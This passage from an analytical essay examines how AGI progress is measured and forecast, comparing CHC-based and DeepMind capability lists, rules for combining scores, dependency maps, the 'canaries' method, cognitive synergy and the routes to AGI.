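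A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness by this standard, and will probably struggle with some real work. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about one person in eleven would qualify. The CHC list has a similarly high endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. A system could be more capable than most educated adults and still fall short of AGI on both lists.

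The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues present describe hypothetical systems, because the tests needed for a real profile do not yet exist. They found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so systems may have trained on the answers. When Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it opened a $200,000 contest for new tests in these four areas and in executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the company planned to name the winners on 1 June. A representative sample of people must still take a winning test before anyone can compute a percentile.

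In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six real AI systems on a different list, of 18 capabilities. They labelled benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability they demand, and estimated the level at which each system begins to fail. They compare this to the high jump. If an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at three, but a record of clearing 85% of all attempts is hard to interpret without the heights. The levels are only loosely tied to human ability, because Prunty and colleagues judged for themselves what share of people would meet each demand. Scores differed more between capabilities than between model families, so current systems appear to share many strengths and weaknesses, and switching to another company's model may not make up for a weakness.

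### What each list leaves out

The CHC list has no separate domain for metacognition or attention. Learning appears mainly as memory storage, and social skills are spread across several domains. For example, recognising emotions in faces comes under vision, and understanding other people's beliefs comes under reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but would measure it across all the faculties. They also divide mathematics and reading and writing among other faculties rather than giving them separate categories. GPT-5 earned 20 of its 57 points in those two domains, so more than a third of its total came from skills that the DeepMind list doesn't treat as separate parts of intelligence. The two lists could therefore give quite different impressions of a language model's progress, even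 with identical test results.

The frameworks also treat physical abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the mind, not its sensors or muscles. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six broad human abilities that they left out, including smell and touch. The DeepMind list includes motor control under generation but leaves touch and smell for later versions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also builds a score from CHC theory, but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. A system without a body could score at most 50% on that scale, but up to 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The choice of weights therefore partly determines what AGI means. As Aguilera Briones points out, CHC theory fixes the domains but lets researchers choose the weights and how to adapt the tests.

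Memory is the hardest case. Many AI systems compensate for a lack of long-term storage by consulting a very large amount of text at once, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them expensive and brittle. They doubt that a long text can replace days or weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues prefer to measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, whatever the mechanism. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools.

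An AI that keeps excellent notes might therefore have a good memory by the DeepMind standard, while Hendrycks and colleagues would still consider its note-taking a contortion. But their test questions may not be able to detect it. A system could use its notes to answer a question about a film it watched last weekend, which could raise the storage score above zero without any advance in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

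The problem also affects reasoning tests. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to almost 100% preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A large part of the apparent reasoning score therefore depended on what the harness carried over. Burnell and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They suggest at least giving the human participants the same tools.

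### From ten scores to one

Hendrycks and colleagues give a total score for convenience, but warn that it can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall and zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Burnell and colleagues give no total because they want to find a system's strengths and weaknesses. But they implicitly combine the scores when they ask whether a system is above the median on all ten faculties, because the answer depends entirely on its weakest faculty.

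Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the common ways of combining scores as members of one family. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, strength in one domain compensates less for weakness in another. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest single score as p goes to minus infinity.

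A system might score 100% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth. The last column of the table gives the result if developers then raise the tenth score to 20%.

| Rule | Assumption about the route | Result | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A point gained in any domain brings AGI equally close | 91% | 92% |
| Geometric mean | Doubling any one score is worth the same, so a point is worth most in the weakest domain | 79% | 85% |
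| Harmonic mean | All work passes through every domain in turn, and a low score slows it down in proportion | 53% | 71% |
| Minimum | Only progress in the weakest domain counts | 10% | 20% |

An observer who uses the arithmetic mean would think the system is close to AGI and the improvement is trivial, while one who uses the minimum would think the system has barely started but has just doubled its ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which supports using a rule lower in the table.

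Fourati rejects the arithmetic mean because a system could look general while failing completely at memory or reasoning. He instead uses the generalized mean, which gives low scores more weight as its exponent p falls, and averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The objection to the arithmetic mean is sound, but the geometric mean depends heavily on how a zero score is treated. If any domain is at zero, the true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-5's zero on memory storage with 1% would have given about 39%, and no test of memory is precise enough to justify either choice. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise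 identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the geometric mean would see a sudden leap towards AGI when the only change was the addition of a mediocre memory.

Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because memory storage accounts for most of the drop from 58%, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not require it. Other systems have since scored far higher on those puzzles, but this does not suggest that their memory improved.

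None of these rules yields a date. Suppose that developers can work on all ten domains at once and that the domains don't depend on one another. If domain i needs Tᵢ more years, AGI will take

T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

In other words, the date depends on the domain that takes longest to complete, which need not be the one with the lowest score.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott (2025) add estimates of this kind to the CHC list. They sort the remaining gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as fundamental as the pretrained Transformers behind current language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs one breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that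 a company would release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

The 95% threshold makes the average stricter than usual. A model must miss fewer than five points in total, so it needs more than half the points in every domain, which rules out a system with no long-term memory. The evidence for the forecast is uneven. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%, which supports the expectation of steady improvement. On a test of whether events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to improve that result as well, but they had no trend to support this.

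### Do human abilities fit machines?

Factor analysis relies on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree, however essential that ability is. Prunty and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring. Employers seldom test whether applicants can perceive their surroundings, since nearly all adults can, but they can't assume the same of an AI system. Otherwise very capable systems still have difficulty acting reliably in visually complex settings. A list based on human differences may therefore miss some of the abilities AI most lacks. The DeepMind list is less prone to this problem because its sources include experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients.

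A high test score can also fail to support the conclusions about a machine that psychologists would draw about a person. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives vocabulary as an example. A child's vocabulary is a useful sign of intelligence because the two tend to go together, but a model's designers choose its vocabulary. The model's training data may also include many old intelligence tests.

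A machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another even when the two go together in people. GPT-5, for example, received full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which the abilities of AI systems rose together with the computing power used to train them. This could simply be because larger training runs improve many skills at once, rather than because machines have their own version of general intelligence.

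The boundaries between domains may also be in the wrong places. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. The models could often do the reasoning but could not process the images properly. GPT-5 also lost points on visual tasks in working memory and speed, so one advance in perception might raise its score in four domains. Forecasters who treated the ten domains as ten separate obstacles would overestimate the remaining work.

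These objections are weaker when a list of human abilities is used to define AGI. If AGI means matching people, then a system that can't do something most educated adults can do is not AGI, however it is built. The list is therefore a reasonable checklist for whether a system has reached AGI. It is less useful for predicting how AI will get there, because systems may gain these abilities in combinations that never occur in people. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to AI, and that AI will develop others that people lack. They also say that researchers have yet to show how much each faculty matters for real work.

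### Can progress towards AGI be gradual?

Roitblat raises the deeper objection that there may be no scale for measuring progress. A well-structured problem, such as winning at chess, has a defined starting position, a set of permitted moves and a clear test of success. Building general intelligence is an ill-structured problem, because nobody has a list of the moves or can measure whether a given move brings the goal closer.

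He compares it to puzzles that people solve by insight. One such puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Someone could try arrangements for years without getting any closer to an answer. The solution is to notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can never fit. If AGI depends on insights like this one, progress may seem to stop for years when only a small step remains. It may also seem rapid on an approach that will never produce AGI. In either case, a score of 57% would not mean that developers were more than halfway to AGI.

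Roitblat also argues that success on a test does not show how the system succeeded. A developer could hire people to work out the rules behind a huge number of puzzles and then train a model to reproduce their answers. The model would pass a reasoning test even though people had done the reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues designed their list to describe what a system can accomplish, and they deliberately leave open how it does so. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine must think as people do. It is less convincing on generality, because a system's method affects how well it copes with tasks outside the test, and memorised answers don't help with a new kind of puzzle. Held-out tasks in many formats make such shortcuts harder, but no finite set of tasks can rule them out. A profile of what a system can do today also gives no reason to expect gradual progress, whereas people naturally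 read a total out of 100 as a measure of how far the system has come.

ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence for both sides. Scores rose abruptly, from under 1% for GPT-5.5 to 63% for Astra, as one would expect from Roitblat's argument. However, ARC Prize had examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two earlier models and found more ability than their scores suggested. The models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the environment as a whole, and they sometimes formed a correct hypothesis and then abandoned it. So at least some of the necessary skills were present before scores rose, and a test that credited partial understanding would probably have shown more gradual improvement.

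## How sub-skills depend on one another

A list of abilities is a pathway only if it states how the abilities depend on one another. The ten-domain lists leave most of these dependencies unspecified. Two forecasters can agree that AI lacks long-term memory, planning and reliable vision, yet disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one expects developers to solve the three problems one after another and the other expects a single advance to solve them all.

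### Kinds of dependency

Four kinds of dependency matter most for a forecast:

- **Prerequisite.** One ability is impossible without another. An AI assistant can't learn from last month's mistakes if it retains nothing from last month.
- **Helpful but not necessary.** Good vision makes it easier for an assistant to use a website, but it could also read the page's code.
- **Substitute.** Either of two abilities will do. Written notes can replace long-term memory for some purposes.
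- **Useful only in combination.** A traveller who can read a map but doesn't know where she is will get lost, and so will one who knows where she is but can't read the map.

In a plain diagram of abilities and arrows, two arrows pointing at "planning" could mean that planning needs both earlier abilities or that either would be enough. Safety engineers avoid this ambiguity with fault trees, which join conditions through AND and OR gates. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) uses fault trees to show which combinations of events could lead to a disaster caused by AI far more intelligent than people. The same notation would work for the combinations of abilities that lead to AGI.

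### What dependencies do to a forecast

Suppose that long-term memory, planning and visual perception each have an 80% chance of arriving within five years. If AGI requires all three and they are independent, its chance of arriving by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. If it requires all three but they are perfectly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on the same larger training runs, either all of them arrive or none does, and the chance is 80%. If any one of them is enough and they are independent, AGI fails to arrive only if all three do, so the chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

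| What AGI needs | Abilities independent | Abilities rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 80% |
| Memory, plus either of the others | 76.8% | 80% |
| Any one | 99.2% | 80% |

The forecast ranges from roughly even odds to near certainty, although the estimate for each of the three abilities is the same in every row. Better tests of those abilities would not help a forecaster choose between the rows.

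An ability can also make another more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose memory has an 80% chance of arriving, and planning has a 90% chance if memory arrives and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Planning's overall chance is still 80% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), but the chance of getting both is 72%, compared with 64% if they were independent. News about one ability is also evidence about the other, so anyone who learns that memory has arrived should raise the chance of planning from 80% to 90%.

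Dependencies affect dates as well. If the three abilities take two, three and four years of work and developers must do them in series, AGI takes the sum, nine years. If developers can work on all three in parallel, it takes the maximum, four years. For a mixture, the time at which ability i arrives is

Tᵢ = dᵢ + max(Tⱼ)

where dᵢ is the work on that ability alone and the maximum covers all its prerequisites j. For example, if memory takes two years, planning takes three more after that, and perception takes four years in parallel, AGI arrives after five years. A breakthrough that cuts perception from four years to one would produce spectacular scores on vision tests but would not bring AGI any closer. Cutting a year from memory would bring AGI forward by a year, even if no popular benchmark measured it.

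When several parallel steps must all be finished, uncertainty about how long each will take lengthens the expected wait. Suppose three steps are each equally likely to take two years or six, independently of the others, for an average of four. All three finish in two years only one time in eight, so the expected wait for the last is 5.5 years. If the steps are substitutes and developers need only the first to succeed, the expected wait is 2.5 years. A forecaster who assumed four years for each step would be too optimistic in the first case and too pessimistic in the second.

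### The 2009 workshop

The first systematic attempt to draw a map of this kind took place at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes the result. The group had hoped for a roadmap but had no agreed starting point or destination, so they settled for a landscape with two axes from developmental psychology. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture.

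On this landscape they placed seven scenarios, each a set of tasks in a particular environment:

- learning to play unfamiliar video games
- understanding stories and scenes
- learning in a preschool
- working through a school reading curriculum
- studying in a high-school class
- making coffee in a stranger's house, a test that Steve Wozniak of Apple suggested
- doing most of the jobs that people do for pay, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed as the goal.

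The map shows where the scenarios sit on the two axes but gives no routes between them. This was partly deliberate. Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory and social interaction, and decided not to put them in order because any order would have favoured one camp of researchers. Those who built robots expected perception and movement to come before language, while those who worked on logic preferred to start with language and inference.

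Even without a set order, the high-school scenario assumes that developers can add perception after reasoning. Hidden staff could handle speech and gesture recognition for the AI, so that researchers could study its reasoning without waiting for better perception. If reasoning has to grow out of perception, a system that does well in the scenario may not lead to AGI. Adams and colleagues quoted a warning that a design meeting some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest without losing what it already has, but they left the problem to individual research groups.

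They also suggested how to judge progress. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the competence areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress. At 50%, its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. Whether that last claim is right depends on what the remaining 10% contains, just as the judgement of a system that beats people in 80% of domains depends on the other 20%.

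### From milestones to directed graphs

Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), examined why the workshop had fallen short. It had only 13 participants, chosen because they mainly researched human-level AI, and they tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own work. The workshop's organisers later compared human-level AI to a mountain with many ways up, where climbers can't tell which is easiest until they reach the top.

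By 2019 the map also looked dated. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that advances in video games called 43.75% of it into question, and that including language models raised the figure to arguably more than half. They therefore described up to half of the milestones as arguably complete, but warned that treating these numbers as realistic measures of progress would be extreme, as would ignoring them. The warning is necessary because video-game learning covers a large area of the map, since games range from very easy to very hard, and the 2009 scenario called for a single system that could learn games its developers had never seen. Much of the progress by 2019 came from systems built for one game, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar for StarCraft II.

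Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed replacing the landscape with a directed graph, in which each node is a scenario and each arrow is a causal relation. They considered three techniques from scenario planning. Scenario network mapping brings about 20 people together for several days to connect 30 to 50 scenarios, while traditional scenario planning uses two to eight. It treats each scenario as both a part of something larger and a whole with its own parts, which suits abilities, such as planning, that consist of smaller abilities. Cognitive maps record what people believe about causes and effects. Fuzzy cognitive maps add weights to the arrows, so a computer can calculate how a change in one node spreads to the others.

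They preferred scenario network mapping for this task. Planners normally use these techniques for things like markets and economic conditions rather than the components of a technology, so it was unclear whether they would work for the parts of a mind. No technique could supply the missing knowledge about which abilities depend on which. But drawing a graph at least requires experts to commit to specific dependencies, which other people can then dispute one at a time.

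### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses a causal graph to find the milestones that would give the earliest warning of a major event. The paper calls these "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts first identify milestones on the way to the event, then draw an arrow from one milestone to another where progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to something important.

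They tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. The interviewers asked what deep learning could not do and turned each limitation into a milestone. They did not ask for a route to human-level AI, because nobody is trained to predict one. An earlier version of the work, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, lists 34 milestones, from grammar and causal reasoning to conscious perception.

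Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, and stressed that theirs was only one of many possible maps. Three candidates for canaries emerged:

- **Symbol-like representations**, which break an input into abstract, separate parts that a system can label and recombine. The arrows lead from here to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
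- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and use it again. It has arrows to continual learning, to reinterpreting old information in the light of new, and to coping with "brittle" environments, where rewards are unclear and feedback is slow. In such an environment, a system has to remember which of its past actions eventually paid off.
- **Positing unobservables**, or using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions. On the map it depends on concept formation and supports causal reasoning.

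The earlier version had only the first two, although it used the same interviews, so the choice of canaries depends on how the map-makers draw and count the arrows. *Canaries in Technology Mines* uses an arrow to mean that progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely, not that the first is necessary. A milestone with many such arrows is worth watching, but the map can't show whether it is a bottleneck, because that would require later milestones to be unreachable without it.

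### How the canaries have fared

By late 2026, AI had reached much of what the map places after symbol-like representations. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in 2025. It is harder to establish whether the canary (the representations themselves) came first, because that depends on what happens inside a system. *H-Probes* (2026) offers some evidence. It studied language models finding routes through small tree diagrams, and found that their internal activity encoded how deep each point was in the tree and how far apart two points were. The pattern held for deeper trees than those used to find it, and something similar appeared in two more natural settings. However, the routes were short, and experiments that changed the internal activity did not prove that the models relied on this structure, since it could be correlated with what they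 actually used.

This is a modest sign of symbol-like structure, and it was published after models had already gained the abilities it was supposed to predict. A canary gives warning only if researchers can detect it before those abilities appear. Models may also have learned grammar and mathematics without the kind of representations the experts had in mind, in which case AI reached those abilities by a different route from the one the arrows describe.

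Flexible memory has improved less, and GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term storage. Narrower systems still need special methods to learn new things without losing old ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict machine maintenance at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. A model that learns from a new configuration may forget the earlier ones, and storing all the old sensor data for retraining is often impractical. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Engineers can therefore reduce forgetting, at least in models built for one purpose, but the result is only weak evidence about general systems that have to remember months of varied work.

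Yet AI has advanced on abilities that the map places after memory. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a brittle environment, and Astra scored 63% on it without the harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. With the harness it scored almost 100%, and this comparison comes close to a direct test of one arrow on the map. Better retention seems to have improved performance in unfamiliar environments, as Cremer and Whittlestone expected, but the score without the harness makes memory look helpful rather than necessary. The harness may have differed in other ways too, and it is debatable whether it counts as flexible memory. AI has partly reached that canary if it does; otherwise, developers have found a substitute that the map omits.

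The evidence on positing unobservables, or inferring things that can't be seen directly, is indirect and mixed. GPT-5 got full marks for understanding other people's beliefs. But the skill's original definition concerns what a system infers from a visual scene, and models were still close to chance on the video test of physical plausibility in 2025. Astra's compact models of ARC-AGI-3's environments may reflect better inference about hidden causes, but no test has isolated this ability.

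Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the only way to judge their method was to try it and track its predictions. Tracking predictions is difficult with this map because it has no pass marks and its arrows allow almost any order of events. It would have been more informative to state in 2021 which memory test a system had to pass and which other scores should rise soon afterwards.

### A newer map, and the problem of order

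*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) arranges 14 domains and 91 sub-skills in three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer. The middle layer includes language, reasoning and understanding other minds, and the top layer includes planning, creativity and moral reasoning. Abilities in a higher layer draw on those below. For example, judging an action morally often requires knowing what the person believed and intended.

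Fang and colleagues assigned abilities to layers by two criteria: which appear earlier in human development, and which supply something that another ability uses. Where the criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to the second. The order in which abilities develop can differ from how they depend on one another in a finished system, just as an arch needs scaffolding only while it is being built. A map of which abilities support which may help explain why a finished system fails at a task, but it is weaker evidence about which ability developers will achieve next.

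Fang and colleagues begin with a pattern they call "ability inversion", in which language models can do well on difficult reasoning tests but make mistakes in counting or simple symbol manipulation. The studies they cite for these mistakes date from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of them. Still, a forecaster who relied on child development would have expected reliable counting long before success on expert-level questions. Fang and colleagues do not claim that AI follows human development, and they acknowledge that building their taxonomy did not independently validate the dependencies it proposes.

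They also sorted 15,934 research papers by the abilities studied. Reasoning appeared in 21.3% of them, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. Papers on understanding other minds were about 31 times as likely to cover social interaction as chance would predict. This overlap shows which abilities researchers study together, not which depend on each other. The low counts also suggest that many of the dependencies in any pathway map will stay untested for some time, because few people study the abilities involved.

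### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who helped write up the 2009 workshop, has argued that partial progress toward AGI may be neither visible nor worth measuring, though all these maps treat it as both. His theory of "cognitive synergy" holds that human-level intelligence depends on several components that work well only together. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine a system that has human-level intelligence with all ten of its critical components, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They don't believe there are literally ten components, but they think real systems may behave roughly this way.

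*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) explains why sub-skills depend on one another. A mind has different kinds of memory, for facts, skills, past events, goals and so on, and each has its own process for creating knowledge. Each process tends to get stuck when the number of possibilities grows too large, and the others help it continue. For example, a planner choosing among ten actions at each of six steps faces a million possible plans. If memories of similar situations rule out all but two actions at each step, only 64 plans remain. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), each process must also recognise when it lacks the information to succeed alone, and then draw on the others.

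A simple formula shows what this would do to test scores. Suppose that a system's performance on real work is the product of the quality of its ten components, each on a scale from 0 to 1. (This is an illustration, not Goertzel's own model.)

| Quality of every component | Performance of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% |

When sub-skills improve steadily, the whole system's performance barely changes for a long time and then rises rapidly. Someone who tested only the whole system would therefore think that developers were failing until shortly before they succeeded. If they tested only the sub-skills, scores of 80% would lead them to expect a nearly finished AGI, when the system could do about a tenth of the work.

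Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger hypothesis, "tricky" cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, some simple special-purpose program will do better than six of the ten components put together. A component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If the hypothesis is right, narrow programs will do better on every test of partial progress, and a project on the right track to AGI will look worse than its rivals. They conclude that researchers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results.

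In the discussion that followed the essay, people suggested using many tests at once, since no narrow program could pass them all. Goertzel answered that the result would depend on how the tests were weighted, and that skill at verbal analogies, for example, correlated with other useful abilities in people but not in the programs of the time. Another commenter, Richard Loosemore, suggested requiring a system to show how it had learned each skill. Goertzel thought developers could fake that too, by programming in the finished skill and revealing it gradually.

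The argument is coherent, but it is also convenient for anyone whose system performs badly. Goertzel and Wigmore were building such a system, OpenCog, though they insisted that they would welcome a good measure of partial progress. A more serious problem is that, if synergy is strong, both a project close to success and a hopeless one would be expected to score poorly, so poor scores are not evidence of either failure or progress.

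### What broad improvement does and doesn't settle

General-purpose language models are the best evidence against the strong versions of the theory. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. If every major component were essential to the rest, a system that lacked one should have been badly impaired everywhere. Tricky synergy is even harder to defend, because it implies that simple narrow programs should beat an incomplete general system on any test, whereas general models have replaced specialised programs in many areas, such as answering questions about a text.

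A defender of synergy could say that language models are unusually broad narrow systems on a path that doesn't lead to AGI, rather than incomplete AGIs. The test scores are consistent with this. But the reply makes the theory very hard to test, since a defender can dismiss any system that improves gradually as the wrong kind.

When abilities improve together, that also doesn't show that they support one another, since larger training runs may have improved them all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that existing methods of inferring abilities from many benchmark results do not sufficiently separate a model's size from its abilities. It proposes an alternative that combines the two kinds of statistical model now in use. This alternative fits results from a large public leaderboard better and predicts scores more accurately for language models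 outside the original data.

In the three-ability forecast, a common cause raises the chance of getting all three from 51.2% towards 80%, as long as it affects every ability that AGI needs. Past gains can't establish that it does, because memory storage, which is one of the requirements, did not improve along with the rest.

Synergy may also matter more for long projects than for the short tasks that make up most tests. A model without lasting memory can solve a mathematics problem in one sitting but may be of little use for a year of research in which each experiment builds on the last. Models that match experts on GDPval's tasks have had a limited economic effect, which is consistent with this, although slow adoption by companies would explain it equally well. A better test would be to give an existing model reliable long-term memory, change nothing else, and measure its performance on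 both month-long projects and ordinary benchmarks. If the abilities are largely independent, the model should improve mainly on tests of memory, but if Goertzel is right about how they interact, its success on the long projects should rise far more than expected from its memory score.

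## The technical routes and what each one assumes

People who agree on which abilities AI lacks can still disagree about how developers will supply them. For example, some expect larger versions of current systems to gain a lasting memory, so they watch spending on computer chips. Others think lasting memory depends on discovering a new kind of system, and current benchmark scores are little help in predicting when that will happen.

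*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four ways AI could progress from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of many agents, and AI that improves itself. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) treats these four as the consensus in the literature. The same mechanisms could take AI to AGI. Self-improvement, through automated AI research, could speed up any of the other three, so it is an accelerator rather than a separate route. The report also distinguishes "evolutions" of current methods, such as adding continual learning, from paradigm shifts, such as a new architecture. Counting those separately gives four routes to AGI: scaling current models, adding a missing component to them, finding a new paradigm, and having many models work together.

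### More of the same

Developers build current systems in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. When the finished model answers a question, it can reason at length or make several attempts and choose the best. A harness adds tools, such as a search engine. People who favour this route expect AGI to come from more of each. The later training stages have already begun to overtake pretraining as the largest use of computing power.

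Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the inputs grow. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying the three gives the growth in "effective compute":

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

That would be about 1,400 times in three years. If investment stopped growing, it would be 4.5 times a year, or about 90 times in three years. The route therefore depends heavily on investment continuing to grow. It also depends on researchers, because the threefold gain from algorithms comes mostly from many small improvements that they have to find.

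More effective compute reliably makes models better at prediction. The error falls roughly as a power of the compute C:

error ∝ C^(−b)

If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by 11%, and a thousand times would cut it by 29%. No comparable law relates prediction error to the ability to run a project. Genewein and colleagues think steady growth in compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in abilities.

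Developers could run out of high-quality text before they run out of money, and some estimates put that later this decade. Models can generate more text, but repeatedly training them on unfiltered model output makes them stagnate or get worse. A better method is to let a model spend a long time on a problem, keep only its best answers, and train the next model to produce answers of that quality at once. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go in a similar way. In the RAND report *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) point out that extra data is not enough. If new algorithms can't extract large gains from it, they expect small AI systems to dominate instead of ever-larger ones.

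Selecting the best answers requires a way to recognise them. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but nobody can write a comparable check for a business strategy, whose results may take years to appear. This route therefore assumes either that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, or that AI can learn to judge that work well enough for its judgments to be used in training.

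The usual argument for scaling is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. In 2022, a DeepMind team thought that scaling data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could produce an agent that does many tasks and learns others with little extra data. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026), a position paper that opposes relying on a single large model, quotes the team's statement. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AGI could come as early as 2026.

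The best evidence for this route comes from 2026, when AI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. However, a computer can check much of this work by verifying the proof, running the program or trying the attack. The results show how far current methods can go on checkable tasks, but they are weak evidence that the skills carry over to other work.

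Evidence against the route comes from tasks without clear answers. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward. The most damaging finding would be that performance on long, ambiguous projects stayed flat while effective compute grew another hundredfold and scores on checkable tasks kept rising. The assumption about transfer would then probably be wrong. A slowdown caused by falling investment would only delay progress along the route.

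### Two verdicts from 2025

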